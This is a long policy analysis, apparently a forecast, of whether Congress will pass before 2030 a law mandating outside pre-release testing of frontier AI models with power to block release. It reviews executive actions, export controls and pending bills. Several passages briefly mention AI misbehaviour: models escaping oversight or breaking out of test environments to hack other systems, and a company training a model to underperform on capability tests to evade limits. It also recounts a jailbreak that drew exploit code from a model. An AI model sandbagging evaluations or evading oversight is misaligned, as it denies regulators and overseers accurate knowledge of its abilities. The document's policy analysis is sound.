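# The probability of a US federal law, before 2030, that requires evaluation of frontier AI models and can block their release

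## What would count as a law that can block a model's release

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Only a few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. As of early December 2026, no US federal statute requires these companies to let an outsider test a new model before release, and Congress has never given a federal agency the specific power to block a release because of test results. The executive branch has pressed companies by other means, including voluntary agreements and export controls. Several members of Congress now want to put both the testing requirement and the blocking power into law.

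Whether they succeed before 2030 depends partly on what one is willing to call success. The law in question is a federal statute, enacted by 31 December 2029, that meets four conditions:

- (a) it binds the developers of frontier models;
- (b) it requires someone other than the developer to evaluate the model;
- (c) it requires this evaluation before release;
- (d) it lets a federal body forbid the release on the results.

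The vehicle makes no difference. A few pages inside the annual defence bill would count as much as a stand-alone AI act.

### Models, evaluations and audits

Legislators who want to regulate frontier models first have to define them. The usual measure is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, often combined with the size of the company. The Great American AI Act, a House draft from earlier in 2026, would cover roughly the companies that train models with more than 10^26 operations and take in more than $500 million a year, according to *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong. Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* adds the cost of the compute, evaluation performance, and research and development spending as criteria.

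Compute is easy to count, but developers keep getting more capability out of the same number of operations, so a fixed compute threshold misses a growing number of strong models. A capability threshold tracks danger more closely, but somebody has to test a model to learn whether the law applies to it. Any of these thresholds satisfies condition (a) if it covers the leading developers.

In a pre-deployment evaluation, testers get access to the model itself before release and try to find out what it can do, for instance whether it can break into computer networks or help someone make a biological weapon. Developers often give government testers a version with its safeguards weakened or removed, as NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* explains. This lets the testers measure what the model is able to do even where the public version might refuse to answer.

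An audit of company practices examines the developer rather than its models. It checks whether the company has a safety policy, follows it, and reports incidents. The first version of the FRONTIER Act, a House bill of July 2026, relied on such audits, along with risk-management frameworks and incident reports, according to a press release on Capitol Releases. Audits are useful, but a company can pass one and then release a model that no outsider has tested.

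A model can do harm before its release, because developers first use new models inside the company to write code and run research, which is called internal deployment. In September 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined other organisations in a letter to Senate leaders that cited models escaping human oversight and called for more examination before both internal and external use. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan House proposal, would require testing at both points. To meet the four conditions, a law only has to cover public release, not internal deployment.

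### CAISI, the federal tester

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department, already does this kind of testing for the government. The Biden administration announced it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It formed its first testing partnerships, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in 2024, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

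On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute, dropping the word "safety" (MeriTalk, *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*). In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The name has since changed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), apparently to match President Trump's preference for "super intelligence" as the federal term for AI. *State Department orders 'super intelligence' wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026) reports that the department has extended this preference to its own emails, speeches and websites. The older abbreviation is still common in the debate over legislation.

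CAISI cannot require developers to submit models for testing or block the release of a model that its testers find dangerous. According to NIST, its role is to make voluntary agreements with developers and help industry write voluntary standards. NIST reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models, by 5 May 2026, when it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

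The US center for AI safety is nonetheless insecure. In November 2026, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) described it as a tiny division that had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. A secretary changed its name and emphasis by announcement in 2025, and another announcement could change them again. A statute would be harder to undo, which is one reason the question is about legislation.

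### What the four conditions leave out

An executive order does not count because it is not a statute. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump issued in June 2026, set up a classified process for measuring what models can do in cyberattacks. The government then asks participating developers for up to 30 days' access to any model above the threshold before its first release to selected partners. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes the scheme as voluntary, and a later president could revoke it. Even if Congress wrote the scheme into law and made the 30 days compulsory, it would not meet condition (d), because the waiting period would end automatically and nobody would have the power to refuse the release.

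A state law would not count even if it banned releases outright, because it is not federal. California, New York and Illinois have enacted statutes on frontier AI, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

Condition (a), that the law must bind, excludes company pledges. The most prominent is the White House accord, the nonbinding agreement that six AI companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Two weeks earlier, ARI and its fellow signatories had objected that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to." The condition also excludes voluntary schemes that Congress writes into statute. The Great American AI Act draft, for example, contains a federal programme for testing models, but taking part would be optional, according to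 the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

The rest of the Great American AI Act draft is a good example of a transparency statute. Large developers would have to publish safety frameworks, report incidents to CAISI and admit licensed auditors twice a year. The LessWrong commentary calls it a "visibility" bill as opposed to a "control" bill, which seems right. The government would learn much about the companies, but no outsider would have to test a particular model before its release. These provisions meet neither condition (b) nor condition (c).

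Condition (b) also excludes a law that has developers test their own models and send the results to an agency, which then decides whether to allow release. American drug regulation works much like this, since the manufacturer runs the trials and the Food and Drug Administration reviews the data. Such a law would give the government real power over AI models, but it would not count, because condition (b) requires someone other than the developer to test the model. The tester can be a federal body or a private organisation, and it does not matter who pays.

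One near miss shows why condition (d) needs stating separately. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) comments on a proposed framework that would require a CAISI evaluation before release. The framework meets the first three conditions, but CAISI could not block a model, and the developer could release it if CAISI missed its deadline. The institute concluded that the requirement would bind developers only as far as CAISI's staff and tools allowed. Even with unlimited staff, though, CAISI could only report its findings.

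The opposite case is an emergency power with no required evaluation. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical means to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported that the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies. Such a power would be a serious intervention, but enacted on its own it would not count, because nobody would have to examine a model before release. Officials would probably learn that a model was dangerous only after it had caused harm.

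### Approval before release, or a power to stop

Condition (d) leaves room for two rather different laws. The difference lies in what happens when the agency does nothing.

On the strict reading, only a licensing law counts, meaning one that bars a developer from releasing a model until a federal body approves it. The broad reading also counts a law that lets the developer release the model if the federal body does not act, provided the law requires an outside evaluation before release and gives that body the power to block the release based on the results.

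US drug law has used both approaches. Under the 1938 Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a company's application for a new drug took effect automatically after a set period, normally 60 days, unless the government objected. Since 1962, the company has had to wait for approval. If the agency is too understaffed to finish a review in time, the first rule lets the drug go on sale anyway, which may put the public at risk, while the second makes the manufacturer wait.

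Hashim and colleagues describe Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, one of three serious current proposals, as a full licensing regime, so it fits the strict reading. The SAFE AI Act fits the broad reading because it requires testing and lets the Commerce Secretary block a model that seems unacceptably dangerous. The revised FRONTIER Act also combines evaluations with a power to block.

A law can count even if it lets officials block a release only in extreme cases. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Representative Sara Jacobs, one of the SAFE AI Act's sponsors, speaks of "targeted emergency authority" for models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Such a power satisfies the broad reading as long as the results of a required evaluation can trigger it and officials can use it before the model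 is released. A power only to recall models already on the market satisfies neither reading. A licensing law that grants approval automatically when the agency misses a deadline falls under the broad reading, whatever its sponsors call it.

Every law that meets the strict reading also meets the broad one, so a law meeting the strict reading can't be more probable than one meeting the broad reading. The gap between the two probabilities depends on politics. In 2023, OpenAI openly supported licensing for powerful models. Since then, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, the federal government has turned against state regulation of frontier AI, and what agreement there was centered on publishing safety frameworks. The MONITOR Act proposes licensing again, but no Republican has backed it so far.

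### The calendar to the end of 2029

Under the Constitution, each two-year Congress ends at noon on 3 January of an odd-numbered year, and each presidential term ends at noon on 20 January.

| Period | Congress | President |
|---|---|---|
| To 3 January 2027 | 119th | Donald Trump |
| 3 January 2027 to 3 January 2029 | 120th | Donald Trump |
| 3 to 20 January 2029 | 121st | Donald Trump |
| 20 January to 31 December 2029 | 121st | The winner of the 2028 election |

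It makes more sense to see the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act as opening positions for the 120th Congress than as bills that the 119th will pass. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act published its text on 2 December 2026, in a release that Targeted News Service carried, and the same service carried Schiff's announcement of the MONITOR Act a day later. The 119th Congress ends about a month after that, and bills that have not become law by then lapse and have to be introduced again. The SAFE AI Act is also only a discussion draft, a term that the Institute for Law & AI explains, in discussing the Great American AI Act, as text released for comment but not yet introduced.

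The deadline is a little over three years from early December 2026. President Trump, whom the Constitution bars from a third election, will be in office for more than two-thirds of that time. The next president will have just over eleven months, working with a Congress in the first year of its term. A bill that reaches the president in the last days of December 2029 could still miss the deadline, because the Constitution gives the president ten days, excluding Sundays, to sign or veto it.

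A law meets the deadline if it is enacted before 2030, meaning that the president has signed the bill or Congress has overridden a veto. It comes into force only when its duties begin to apply, which can be much later. Hashim and colleagues note that most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not take effect for 18 months. If a law with that delay were signed after June 2028, its main duties would not begin until 2030 or later, but it would still count if it were signed before the deadline. This would be the case for any such law that the next president signed in time. Under the SAFE AI Act, however, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, so for the first 18 months the government might be able to stop models without the compulsory evaluations that should inform that decision.

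Delay can also come after the effective date, if a court suspends the law or an agency is slow to write the rules. Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act in 2022, and the Institute for Security and Technology observed that four years later there was still no settled definition of the incidents companies must report.

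## What the executive branch can do without a new law

In June 2026 the Trump administration used a 2018 trade statute to take two AI models off the market. Two weeks later OpenAI held back a third model at officials' request. The extent of these powers affects the chances of a new law. If a president can already stop a release, he has less need to ask Congress for that power, but a company that has just lost its best product for nearly three weeks has good reason to want rules.

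### Executive Order 14409 and the unpublished framework

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary scheme for testing models before release, on 2 June 2026. The order's text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), has the Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decide which models score high enough on the classified cyberattack benchmark to count as "covered frontier models". After the government's window of up to 30 days, a covered model goes to "trusted partners" that officials and the developer choose together. On this wording, only cyber skill matters, so a model that could help someone design a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside the order.

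An earlier, unsigned draft had a window of 90 days, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The signed order's window is shorter, and it ends when the trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. The order sets no limit on how long the partners may have the model to themselves, and Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that a cooperative developer could restrict it to them indefinitely.

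Under Section 3(c), the order cannot be read as authorizing any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Just Security's article argues that the president could not have imposed one anyway, because the order cites no specific statute and the courts would quickly have blocked a permit system without one. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists the ways a voluntary scheme can fail: major developers may decline to join, the criteria may be too narrow, or the review may be too short to find the risks. It also notes that the order came with no new funding.

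The order gave officials 60 days to work out the details with industry. On 3 August the White House announced that they had met the deadline, but it would not publish the framework. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports an official's explanation that the administration did not mean to "broadcast" the document to everyone merely because it was unclassified. On 4 August officials went through it with a group of companies but did not let anyone scan or photograph it. Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) says the firms that must follow the framework are therefore working largely from memory.

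Outsiders know about the framework only from leaks. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reported that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks, but defines neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national security risk". One source described the definition as the government telling companies "you know what I mean". The framework excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. During the 30 days, the developer must store the model in a high-security environment, log who uses it and limit its own employees' access.

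The limit on employees is surprising because it affects internal deployment, which most earlier proposals ignored. Nolan (2026) highlights this limit in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, and also notes that the framework leaves out open models, so it misses the Chinese releases that worry Washington most, from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Officials also told companies to submit models as close to launch as possible, which makes the test more realistic but leaves little time to fix serious problems without delaying the launch.

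Developers do use the process. OpenAI put its Astra model through it in late summer. Astra was the first model the company rated "critical" for cyber capability on its own scale, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the review a "productive process", according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). Conner noted in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that the framework was still unpublished on 13 October.

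A voluntary process under political control can reduce outside evaluation as well as add to it. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until it had made sure that American systems were secure, according to *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle. The British government's AI Security Institute had helped test an Anthropic model before its launch in June.

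### The export-control directive of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, a week after the president signed the order. Both are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was for the general public and had safeguards that blocked risky cybersecurity requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, the company's programme for defensive security work.

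Researchers at Amazon then found a "jailbreak", a way past Fable's safeguards. They prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that showed how to exploit the flaw. After the government learned of their report, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter, received on 12 June, that barred it from giving either model to foreign nationals without a licence. The ban applied worldwide and covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg story in News Times (2026).

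The ban did not apply to American customers, but it took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. Because any session might have belonged to a foreigner and violated the ban, the company switched both models off for everyone.

The two sides disagree about what caused the export controls. A senior administration official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to concerns about Fable (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). In this account, Amazon raised the concerns and Anthropic did not take them seriously. In July, members of a House committee asked Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), about a report that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House. Kessler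 would neither confirm nor deny the report, but said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" (S&P Global, 2026). He said it was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, and that CAISI was the part of the department that made such assessments.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the jailbreak as narrow, consisting essentially of asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. According to the company, officials had given only verbal evidence, and other public models could find the same minor bugs. Anthropic argued that applying the directive's standard to every developer would stop all new releases, because no developer can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks. It later tested other models and found that every one, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5, could produce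 the same exploit demonstration as Fable.

Neither side has published enough to settle the matter, and they are partly arguing about different things, since Anthropic tested what the jailbreak made possible while the official objected to the company's conduct. If Anthropic's tests are right, the security case for singling out Fable was weak. Anthropic also reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong, which is hard to reconcile with a ban that Kessler attributed to the department's own risk assessment.

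The government backed down in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to organisations on an approved list, including their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. He kept the restrictions on Fable 5. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

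Anthropic had to give something in return. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Lutnick attached conditions and the company accepted them. The secretary himself spoke of two weeks' work to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests, according to Bove (2026). Anthropic's own announcement describes a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases and also flags more harmless coding work. It then makes four commitments to the government:

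- earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, so that officials can test both before a broad release;
- quick warnings about serious jailbreaks and misuse;
- staff and computing power for joint research;
- work on a shared but voluntary testing standard for the industry.

Officials thus obtained a promise of pre-release evaluation from one company, Anthropic, by taking its product away. No published rule specified what the company had to do to get the product back.

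### The limits on GPT-5.6

A request from the White House was enough to get OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. The Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy made the request while Fable was still offline, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The government approved access customer by customer, according to Stan's *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* (2026). On 26 June OpenAI released the model to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials.

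Altman told employees that the restricted release was "not our preferred long term model". OpenAI publicly complained that such limits keep the best tools from the people who need them, including cyber defenders, but it called the step the strongest path to a wider release within weeks, according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that the administration had approved a broad launch by 8 July.

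No law required OpenAI to agree. The centre, a liberal think tank, is certain that the company had noticed what happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier. The centre is inferring a motive, but Kessler came close to confirming the general point in July, when he was asked what would happen if the next developer did not come forward voluntarily. He answered that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". The executive order sets no penalty for developers that stay away, but the export law provides one.

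### How far the export law reaches

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a licence to send sensitive goods, software or technology abroad. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) usually does this by publishing a rule that names the items and destinations. It can also privately tell a single company that certain transactions now need a licence, in what lawyers call an "is informed" letter. BIS used one in August 2022 to stop Nvidia from selling its best AI chips to China, weeks before it published a general rule.

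An export can also take place without anything leaving the country. If a company in California shows controlled technology to a Chinese engineer in the next office, the regulations treat this as an export to China. US citizens and permanent residents do not count as foreign persons, but people on work visas do. This "deemed export" rule allowed a trade law to determine who could log in to a chatbot. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the directive the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

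It was also a legally adventurous one. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two provisions behind the letter. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other allows a letter to a company when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will end up with the military intelligence services of certain countries, such as China and Russia. The firm sees several problems with applying them to Fable:

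- Commerce had never before treated a model itself as controlled technology. The law defines technology as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, and the letter does not name that item.
- In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS took the view that using software remotely through the cloud is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. Fable's customers used it in just this way.
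- A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that legislators think it lacks that power now.
- The military-intelligence provision concerns particular countries, whereas the ban covered every foreigner in the world.

Within a week, four members of the House, two from each party, also asked in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026) whether the department had skipped the interagency review and public notice that the statute requires for controls on emerging technology. Kessler told the House committee that "is informed" letters do not necessarily go through the same interagency process as licence applications.

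These objections might not get far in court. Congress exempted decisions under the export statute from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the law companies normally use to challenge an agency for acting arbitrarily or without public comment. A challenger can still argue that the department exceeded the power Congress gave it or violated the Constitution. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued partly on the first ground. But Commerce withdrew the controls 18 days after imposing them, so the court may never rule on whether they were lawful. A short ban is hard to test in court, but it can still harm a developer that is racing its competitors.

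The regulations do not apply to most technology and software that is available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. A developer that has put a model's weights on the internet for anyone to download therefore has a strong argument that the rules no longer cover them. The government has the least control over these open models, which nobody can recall, and the most over models that run on the developer's own servers, which the developer could switch off itself if something went wrong.

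The department probably could not lawfully stop a purely domestic release. If only citizens and permanent residents in the United States can use a model, there is no export, deemed or otherwise. The June ban worked as a domestic ban because Anthropic could not tell its users apart, a problem that a company could reduce with identity checks. The checks would be awkward for business customers, who employ foreigners and build models into their own software, and the developer would lose its foreign markets, but it could still sell to Americans. It could also keep using the model internally, as long as it kept foreign staff away from it. That restriction would hurt frontier developers, which employ many foreign researchers, but it would not stop their work.

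### Emergency powers, defence production and procurement

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets a president who has declared a national emergency prohibit transactions in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. The emergency must involve a threat that comes at least in substantial part from abroad. Presidents used the act to maintain export controls for most of 2001 to 2018, when the older export statute had lapsed, so it could probably support another ban on foreign access. It is poorly suited to blocking a model that an American company offers to Americans. Congress also exempted "information or informational materials" from the act, and federal judges relied on this exemption in 2020 when they blocked Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok. A developer would surely argue that the exemption also covers a model's answers.

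The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president direct scarce materials and services towards national defence and make companies put government orders first. An administration could use these powers to demand a model for the armed forces, but it would have to interpret them very broadly to forbid a sale to anyone else. The act's power to collect information from industry is more useful here. President Biden relied on it in Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 to make developers report very large training runs and the results of their safety tests. President Trump rescinded that order on his first day back in office in January 2025. A later president could revive the reporting duty. Officials would then see the developers' own test results but would still have no clear power to block a model because of them.

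The government can also attach conditions to what it buys. Axios' *AI+ Government* counts procurement guidelines among the building blocks of a "shadow AI policy", alongside export controls and voluntary testing. More harshly, the government can label a company a "supply chain risk", which also threatens its business with federal contractors. The Defense Department has been trying to apply this label to Anthropic since February, after a dispute over a contract for classified systems, and the Center for American Progress describes a continuing fight in the federal courts. But a developer can still sell to everyone else. The government also wants these models badly. In a memorandum of 5 June, Trump told the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available" to their staff, and a boycott would deny those staff access.

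### The White House accord

After the conflicts of June, the administration reached an agreement with AI developers on 29 September, formally the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". It is a four-point plan for independent audits and stronger internal controls. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* lists the signatories as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

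The accord had no dates at first. The administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, had to supply them. It formally adopted its charter in October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*) and is chaired by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. The task force met the companies on 3 December, and they agreed to a timetable (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it will have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

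Companies can meet most of these deadlines by appointing people and writing documents. The timetable sets a date by which a company must hire an auditor, but no date by which the auditor must finish any work, and it doesn't require a company to hold back a model until an audit is done. Companies choose their own auditors, and the accord provides no penalty if a company misses a date. The administration can still apply informal pressure, such as another letter from the Commerce Department, but it would be odd to stop a model on national security grounds because a board committee had not met.

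### Is this licensing under another name?

Many critics from different political camps say that the administration already runs a licensing system. The Center for American Progress argues that the administration's steps together amount to one, though it concedes that no single step creates one. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours free markets, complains of a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes the June order as a disguised system of involuntary preapproval and cites what happened to Fable and GPT-5.6 as proof.

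A White House official told CNBC that the White House does not approve releases by private companies, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). In the same report, two people familiar with the matter said that the administration had begun to dictate which companies and organisations could use the newest models, a choice that Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves.

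The critics' description was nearly accurate for a few weeks in the summer, when OpenAI waited for approval and Anthropic could supply Mythos 5 only to customers on a government list. But it overstates what the law required. Anthropic needed no approval to launch Fable, which was on sale for three days before the government reacted, and OpenAI could have refused the request about GPT-5.6, although it would have taken a serious risk.

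The administration's power is more like an occasional veto than a licensing system. A company that applies for a drug licence knows what evidence to submit, who will judge it and how to appeal. A developer in 2026 may not know whether its model is covered, and an official who blocks its release one week may allow it the next for unpublished reasons. The veto works best against closed models from companies that have many foreign users and depend on the government's goodwill, and its legal basis is doubtful.

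### What only a statute could add

A statute's most important addition would be a duty to submit to outside testing before release, which neither the executive order nor the export law contains. It could also cover what the export law misses, including releases to Americans and the developer's own use of a model. It could require tests of open models before the weights are public, since a block would do little good afterward. And it could cover risks from biological weapons or loss of human control, whereas the executive order's benchmark measures only cyber skill.

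Congress could also supply money and some permanence, which the framework lacks. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who sponsors the FRONTIER Act, wants to move oversight away from the intelligence agencies and argues that it "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned". Even while protesting the June directive, Anthropic repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent statutory process based on technical facts.

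A law of this kind would limit the executive branch as well as strengthen it. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to require disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override whenever officials restrict a model, whichever law they use, so these safeguards would also apply to export letters. Kessler saw no need for a change and told the House committee that more regulation does not equate to more national security. The White House would be giving up some of the freedom it had in June in return for powers that are easier to defend in court, and it is unclear whether a president would agree to that.

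## How the main bills would test and block models

On 29 September 2025, before the conflicts of summer 2026, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. Their bill would require developers to submit AI models to federal testing but would not let anyone block a model because of the results. The three serious proposals of December 2026 add the power to block a model. They differ over who does the testing and what happens if officials never reach a decision.

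### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* would give the Secretary of Energy 90 days to create an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program, according to its entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws (2025). The programme would offer standardised and classified tests of how likely a system is to cause harmful incidents. The Energy Department is a sensible choice to run classified tests because its laboratories already look after the country's nuclear weapons.

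Under the text introduced in the U.S. Senate, a developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations would have to join the programme and, on request, hand over material such as code, training data and model weights. A developer that refused could not legally deploy the model and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

But the ban applies only to developers that refuse to take part. A company that cooperated fully could release its model even if it did terribly in every test. The scheme therefore meets conditions (a) and (b) but fails (d). It arguably meets (c), although a developer only has to be taking part when it deploys the model, and the tests might not be finished by then.

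The bill leaves the decision on permanent federal oversight for later. Within 360 days of enactment, the Secretary would have to send Congress a detailed plan for that oversight, based on the programme's findings. Officials would also have to develop options for preventing or managing artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. The bill names nationalisation as one option. If the bill became law on 1 July 2027, the plan would be due by late June 2028. Congress would then have about 18 months to pass a second law with a real blocking power before 2030.

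In September 2026, the AI bill's sponsors were pressing congressional leaders to hold a vote on it, Solender reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026).

### The SAFE AI Act

The SAFE AI Act, short for Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence, comes from Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican from Utah. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three current proposals. Government evaluators working inside the AI companies would run the required tests, both before a model is used internally and before it is released.

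SAFE would require models to meet safety standards that the government sets, so its evaluators could find that a model breaks a rule. Hawley and Blumenthal's testers could only describe what they found.

It is less clear how dangerous a model must be before the Commerce Secretary can block it. Hashim and colleagues describe a power to block models that seem "unacceptably dangerous", while Jacobs has spoken of a narrower emergency authority. These may be two powers or two descriptions of the same one. If there are two, the Secretary could block a model that fails a safety standard but poses no immediate threat, but if there is only the emergency power, the company might face a fine and release the model anyway.

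SAFE would impose civil penalties for violations, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, which also promises companies "due process". The bill would also hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, such as breaking into a business's computers. Under ordinary negligence law, the business would generally have to show that the developer had been careless. Jacobs had such cases in mind when she complained of models that "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems".

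The liability rule makes SAFE less dependent on its own tests. Evaluators will miss some dangers, and a developer that expects to pay for the resulting damage has a reason to keep looking after they finish. But liability works poorly for the worst catastrophes, because a company cannot pay for damage that exceeds its own value. A power to stop the model in advance adds most in those cases.

### Limits on how fast models improve

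SAFE also tries to regulate the pace of AI development. Leading developers increasingly use their models to research the next ones. If each generation speeds up work on the one after it, progress could accelerate until neither the company nor the government can test a model before its successor exists. According to Hashim and colleagues, SAFE is the first bill to directly address this process, which researchers call recursive self-improvement.

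The draft lets CAISI require a company to specify and respect "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development. Under a bound on capabilities, for example, a company might report that its current model can complete 40% of a fixed set of research tasks without help, and commit to keeping the next model below 60% until evaluators have examined it. If the new model scored 75%, the company would have to stop and wait. A bound on inputs might cap the computing power the company devotes to AI research.

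Both kinds have problems. A company that wants to go faster could train its model to do badly on the chosen tasks, or choose tasks on which progress is slow. Inputs are easier to count, but a new algorithm can produce a large jump in capability without any more computing power. Much would also depend on whether CAISI could reject a bound that was too generous, because otherwise companies could set bounds too high to constrain them.

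CAISI could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. This may be the easier rule to enforce, since evaluators inside the company could see whether people still choose the experiments and review the results. They would have to watch for engineers who comply only formally, approving hundreds of AI proposals an hour without reading them.

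Most of the bill's measures would not take effect for 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues call the bill's biggest problem. Some delay is hard to avoid, because the government would have to recruit evaluators and write safety standards. But compulsory testing doesn't need finished standards. CAISI already tests models under voluntary agreements, so Congress could make the testing compulsory within a few months and let the standards follow. The sponsors could make that change without changing the rest of the draft.

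### The MONITOR Act

In September, Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that one of the most promising ideas was to put truly independent monitors inside AI companies to evaluate and report risks. He wanted a law that would require this of every company. Less than three months later, he announced the MONITOR Act, which goes much further and proposes full licensing.

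Under the bill, private evaluators called independent verification organisations would test models, and a new regulator in the Commerce Department would run the system and could block dangerous models. The regulator would need staff who understood the test reports well enough to notice a bad one, but it would not need a large team of its own testers.

Under MONITOR, a developer would know in advance that it needed permission and whom to ask, which it does not know under the Trump administration's current approach. Hashim and colleagues are therefore too generous to the current approach when they say that MONITOR would in effect formalise it.

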